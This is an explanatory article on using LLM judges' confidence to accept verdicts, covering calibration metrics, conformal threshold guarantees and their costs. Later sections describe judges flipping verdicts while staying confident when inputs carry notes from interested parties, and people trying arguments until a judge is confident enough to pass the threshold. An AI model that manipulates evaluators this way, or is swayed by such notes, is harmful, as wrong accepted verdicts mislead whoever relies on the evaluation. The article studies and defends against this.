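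Confidence doesn't reliably expose these shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language-model judges on 84 cases that a typed decision model had gotten wrong with high confidence. The judges made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent.

One proposed explanation is that the wording of the grading criterion pointed clearly to one answer, so every judge gave that answer even though the label was different. If so, the same wording could make a wrong verdict confident, unanimous and hard to change. Alternatively, the human raters may have disagreed about these cases, and some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable verdicts.

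## Using confidence to decide which verdicts to accept

Asking nine judges about every item is expensive, so many developers accept one judge's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and send the other items to a stronger model or a person. Researchers call this *selective evaluation*.

Two numbers describe how well it works. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts that the pipeline accepts, and the *accepted error rate* is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. For a confidence c and a threshold λ,

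$$\text{coverage}=\Pr(c\ge\lambda),\qquad \text{accepted error rate}=\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid c\ge\lambda)$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of verdicts accepted. It lowers the error rate among accepted verdicts only if the judge's more confident verdicts are right more often. If they are, a developer can compensate for overconfidence by raising the threshold.

### How far judges overstate their confidence

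Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench. The judges' stated confidence had a median calibration error of about 31 percentage points. Two large open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest errors, about 12 points, and Mistral-Nemo had the highest, 74 points. The highest errors are hard to interpret because four judges were right on at most 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why.

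They also argue that the usual calibration error gives too little weight to the extremes of the scale, where a pipeline accepts or discards verdicts. Their alternative, the TH-Score, uses only verdicts with confidence close to 0 or 100 (within 10 points, in the main results):

$$\text{TH-Score}=\left(e^{\,\text{accuracy}-0.5}-1\right)\times\text{percentage}$$

Accuracy is the share of these verdicts that are right, and percentage is the share of all verdicts they make up. A judge that guesses scores zero, and the score is higher for a judge that is accurate on a larger share of cases.

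Combining accuracy and coverage in one number hides the trade-off between them, which developers usually want to decide for themselves. A judge with 90% accuracy on 30% of its verdicts scores about the same as one with 70% accuracy on 67% of them, although the second is wrong three times as often on the verdicts that are accepted. Taken literally, the formula also penalizes a judge for being wrong at 5% confidence, even though a calibrated judge should usually be wrong at that level. Several of the published scores are also about half what the formula gives. For example, GPT-4.1 was right on 83.5% of the verdicts in these ranges, which made up 38% of the total. The formula gives 15.1, but the published score is 7.55.

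The accuracy and coverage figures behind the scores are more useful. When Tian and colleagues widened the ranges from 10 points to 15, GPT-4.1's coverage rose from 38% to 74%, and its error rate rose from 17% to 31%. Judges rarely state very low confidence, so this is roughly equivalent to lowering the threshold from 90 to 85. GPT-4.1's confidence clearly carried some information, but this small change added a large group of verdicts that were right only about 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

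As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose a "fuser", a model that reads several judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations and then gives its own verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3%, and the calibration error fell from 11.8 to 6.4 points. But a simple majority vote of the judges reached 80%, and only four of the twelve fusers beat it, while seven did worse. As the fuser, GPT-4o disagreed with the majority on 118 pairs and was wrong on 112 of them. The gain therefore depends heavily on which model is the fuser, and a developer would need labelled examples to check whether a particular model helps.

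Newer judges still give high confidence to many of their wrong verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap typed decision model, with sixteen other judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to between 25% and 41% of its wrong pairwise verdicts, and JEV did so for between 12% and 21%, so a rule that accepts verdicts at or above 0.9 would have accepted all of these errors.

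It is less clear which kind of confidence works best for setting a threshold. On 490 pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its token probabilities. When the stated probability that response A was better exceeded 0.8, it averaged 0.88, and A won 76% of the time. When the token probability exceeded 0.8, it averaged 0.98, and A won 61% of the time.

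By contrast, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, found that stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 across four open models and three benchmarks. Low calibration error can be misleading here. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.059 but an AUROC of 0.485. Its token probabilities had a larger calibration error, 0.092, but an AUROC of 0.752, so they would have been much more useful for choosing which verdicts to accept.

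### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Developers can avoid trusting the judge's numbers by setting the threshold on examples that people have already labelled. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they count the labelled examples the judge would accept, n, and the errors among them, k. They then work out the highest true error rate R that is still reasonably compatible with those counts:

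$$\hat R^{+}=\sup\{R:\Pr(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}$$

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n verdicts if each is wrong with probability R, and δ is the risk the developer will tolerate of choosing a bad threshold. The procedure stops before this upper limit exceeds the target. For example, suppose the target is 10%, δ is 0.1, and the judge's confidence meets the threshold on 200 labelled examples. With 12 errors, the upper limit is about 9% and the threshold passes, but with 16 errors, the limit is about 11% and the threshold fails, even though the observed error rate is 8%.

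The margin for bad luck matters in practice. Jung and colleagues aimed for at least 85% agreement with people on real chatbot conversations, using 500 labelled examples and repeating the experiment 1,000 times. When they took GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value and accepted every verdict above 0.85, they reached the target in 0.1% of the runs. When they chose the threshold so that the labelled examples just met the target, they reached it in 54%. Their full method reached it in 91% and still accepted 63% of verdicts, most of them from cheaper models. That method measured confidence by showing the judge several sets of example human preferences and averaging the resulting probabilities, rather than by using stated confidence.

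Badshah and colleagues use a simpler condition from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that turn any confidence score into a guarantee by checking it on labelled examples. For a target error rate α, the accepted examples must satisfy

$$k-\alpha n\le -1$$

With a 10% target and 200 accepted examples, this condition allows up to 19 errors, while the stricter method of Jung and colleagues allows 14. The looser condition guarantees only that the error rate stays below the target on average over all the sets of labelled examples a developer might have drawn. The method of Jung and colleagues keeps the error rate below the target for at least nine in ten of those sets.

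On MT-Bench, Badshah and colleagues accepted between 25% and 54% of verdicts, depending on the judge, with error rates just under 10%. Accepting every verdict with a token probability above 0.9 gave error rates between 18% and 25%. They also averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses, which doubles the number of calls but prevents a preference for one position from being mistaken for confidence.

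Other work changes what happens to uncertain verdicts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an unsure judge searches the web and tries again before the case goes to a person. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), a system first narrows several responses to a shortlist and picks a winner only if it can certify the choice.

These guarantees hold even if the judge is overconfident. If its confidence predicts its accuracy poorly, the labelled examples will include many confident errors, and the procedure will raise the threshold or accept nothing, which reduces coverage.

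### The assumption behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if later inputs and the labelled ones are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical properties. A random sample of last month's essays meets this condition if next month's essays are of the same kind. The condition fails if some of next month's essays arrive with a note saying a professor has already approved them, and none of the labelled essays had one.

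Changing which chatbots were judged did little harm in a test by Jung and colleagues. They set thresholds on responses from one group of chatbots, and the thresholds still met their targets more than 90% of the time on responses from another group. But the new chatbots weren't trying to sway the judge. Badshah and colleagues list changed prompts and strategic behaviour by models among the things that could weaken their guarantee.

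Corrections to a judge's stated probabilities are less reliable when the new task differs more from the one they were fitted on. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, with tasks ranging from school mathematics to summarization. For their eight main judges, all small open models, a standard correction made the probabilities worse than no correction in 34% of transfers. A simpler correction fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new task made them worse in only 9%. Each test used only 24 items, so individual results are noisy, but the averages clearly favour fitting the correction to labels from the new task.

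They also prove that some new labels are necessary unless the developer makes assumptions about the new task. Two tasks could have inputs and confidence scores that look identical, even though the judge is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Any procedure without labels must report the same accuracy estimate for both, so it will be at least 25 points off on one of them. An influence that changes a judge's verdicts but not its confidence creates the same problem, because the change can't be detected from the confidence scores alone.

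### An invented example with 1,000 verdicts

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts on ordinary inputs, and the pipeline accepts those with a confidence of at least 90 and sends the rest to a person. It accepts 600 verdicts, of which 570 are right. Of the judge's other 400 verdicts, 280 are right. Coverage is 60%, and the error rate among accepted verdicts is 5%.

Now suppose that the same 1,000 inputs each include a note arguing for the worse response, perhaps from the person who wrote it. The note reverses a fifth of the 570 confident right verdicts, which makes 114 new errors. The 30 that were already wrong stay wrong. What happens next depends on the judge's confidence in the reversed verdicts:

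| | Ordinary inputs | With the note, confidence stays above 90 | With the note, confidence in reversed verdicts falls below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted verdicts | 600 | 600 | 486 |
| Accepted errors | 30 | 144 | 30 |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| Accepted error rate | 5% | 24% | 6% |

If confidence falls, the threshold sends 114 more verdicts to a person, and the error rate among accepted verdicts barely changes. If confidence stays high, that error rate rises almost fivefold, and the pipeline's records would not show the increase because coverage and the confidence scores stay the same.

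The notes don't have to be common to break a guarantee. If a share m of inputs carry one and confidence stays high, the accepted error rate is

$$0.05(1-m)+0.24\,m$$

At m = 0.10, this is 6.9%. A developer who had promised at most 6% would break that promise once slightly more than 5% of inputs carried a note.

The evidence suggests that real judges fall between the last two columns. Dutta and Moharir's judges usually stated slightly lower confidence after a flip, so a strict threshold would probably have excluded only some of the reversed verdicts. The responses themselves can also influence a judge. When Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs where the wrong response was more elaborately written, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.76, compared with 0.84 on pairs written in the same style.

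### Practical responses and their costs

The most direct response is to include influenced inputs among the labelled examples used to set the threshold. A developer could add notes, expert opinions or earlier scores to some of them. The main drawback is the amount of labelling. Even if the judge makes no errors, certifying a 5% error rate with 90% confidence takes 45 accepted examples, and each kind of influence needs its own set. Li and colleagues found that about 100 labels per task were enough to choose a threshold fairly safely, provided they allowed for sampling error. Allowing for it cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

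However, there may be no good threshold. If reversed verdicts have the same spread of confidence as the others, a stricter threshold removes both in equal proportion. Afrin and Shihab point out that recalibrating the scores doesn't improve the trade-off between coverage and errors if the verdicts stay in the same order. Recalibration can even make results worse if the developer doesn't reset the threshold. In their test with a fixed threshold of 0.5, a correction fitted on other tasks cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the total penalty for errors and rejected verdicts.

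Removing an influence before the judge sees it takes no extra calls or labels. Most judges don't need to know who wrote a response, what score another judge gave it or what its author thinks of it, so this information can be deleted. Deletion works less well when the extra text might be relevant, as when a student correctly points out a mistake in the marking scheme. It also can't remove an influence that is part of the response, such as an impressive style or a fake citation. A system that lets the judge search the web brings in outside text deliberately. Labelled examples can cover ordinary search results, but not a page that someone has written to mislead the judge.

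A developer can also challenge a sample of accepted verdicts to estimate how many would flip. Suppose they pick 200 verdicts, test each with a challenge and a neutral follow-up in separate conversations, and find that 20% flip under the challenge. The standard error is about 3 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a judge that rarely flips from one that often does. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 costs about $12 per 1,000 judgments, so the 400 extra calls would cost about $5, or somewhat more because follow-ups are longer. The developer can measure flips without labels but needs them to tell harmful flips from helpful ones. The result applies only to the challenges the developer tried.

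Using several judges requires several calls per item. A split among the judges is a useful sign that a verdict might flip, but if every judge's prompt includes the same note, it may sway them all. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) explains that the developer also needs more labelled examples to learn how to combine the judges, because each extra judge uses up some of the labels available for calibration and validation. It may be better to use two copies of one judge and include the note in only one copy's prompt. If their verdicts differ much more often than those of two copies without the note, the note is probably responsible. This doubles the number of calls per item, but developers could do it only for items that come with a note.

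### Confidence as one signal among several

The best argument for still using a judge's confidence is that it saves a lot of money on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues had JEV judge each pair in both orders and passed uncertain pairs to GPT-6, using a threshold fixed in advance. GPT-6 received 31% of 1,610 new pairs, and the combined system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. JEV's confidence also predicted one kind of instability well. Swapping the order of the responses reversed 95 verdicts, and only 3 of them had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

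The savings shrink when the task is hard for the cheap judge. On two new sets of difficult pairs, the same approach matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. These experiments also measured only influences that nobody had designed to beat the threshold. People who benefit from a verdict can try different arguments until one makes the judge confident enough for the pipeline to accept that verdict without a second look.

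Low confidence is therefore a good reason to review a verdict. So is a message to the judge from someone with a stake in the result, even when the judge's confidence is high. In the invented example, if 10% of inputs carry such a message, a developer who reviews both kinds of verdict adds 60 reviews to the original 400. This lowers coverage from 60% to 54% and brings the accepted error rate back to 5%. About 25% of the extra reviews would find an error, close to the 30% among ordinary low-confidence verdicts.
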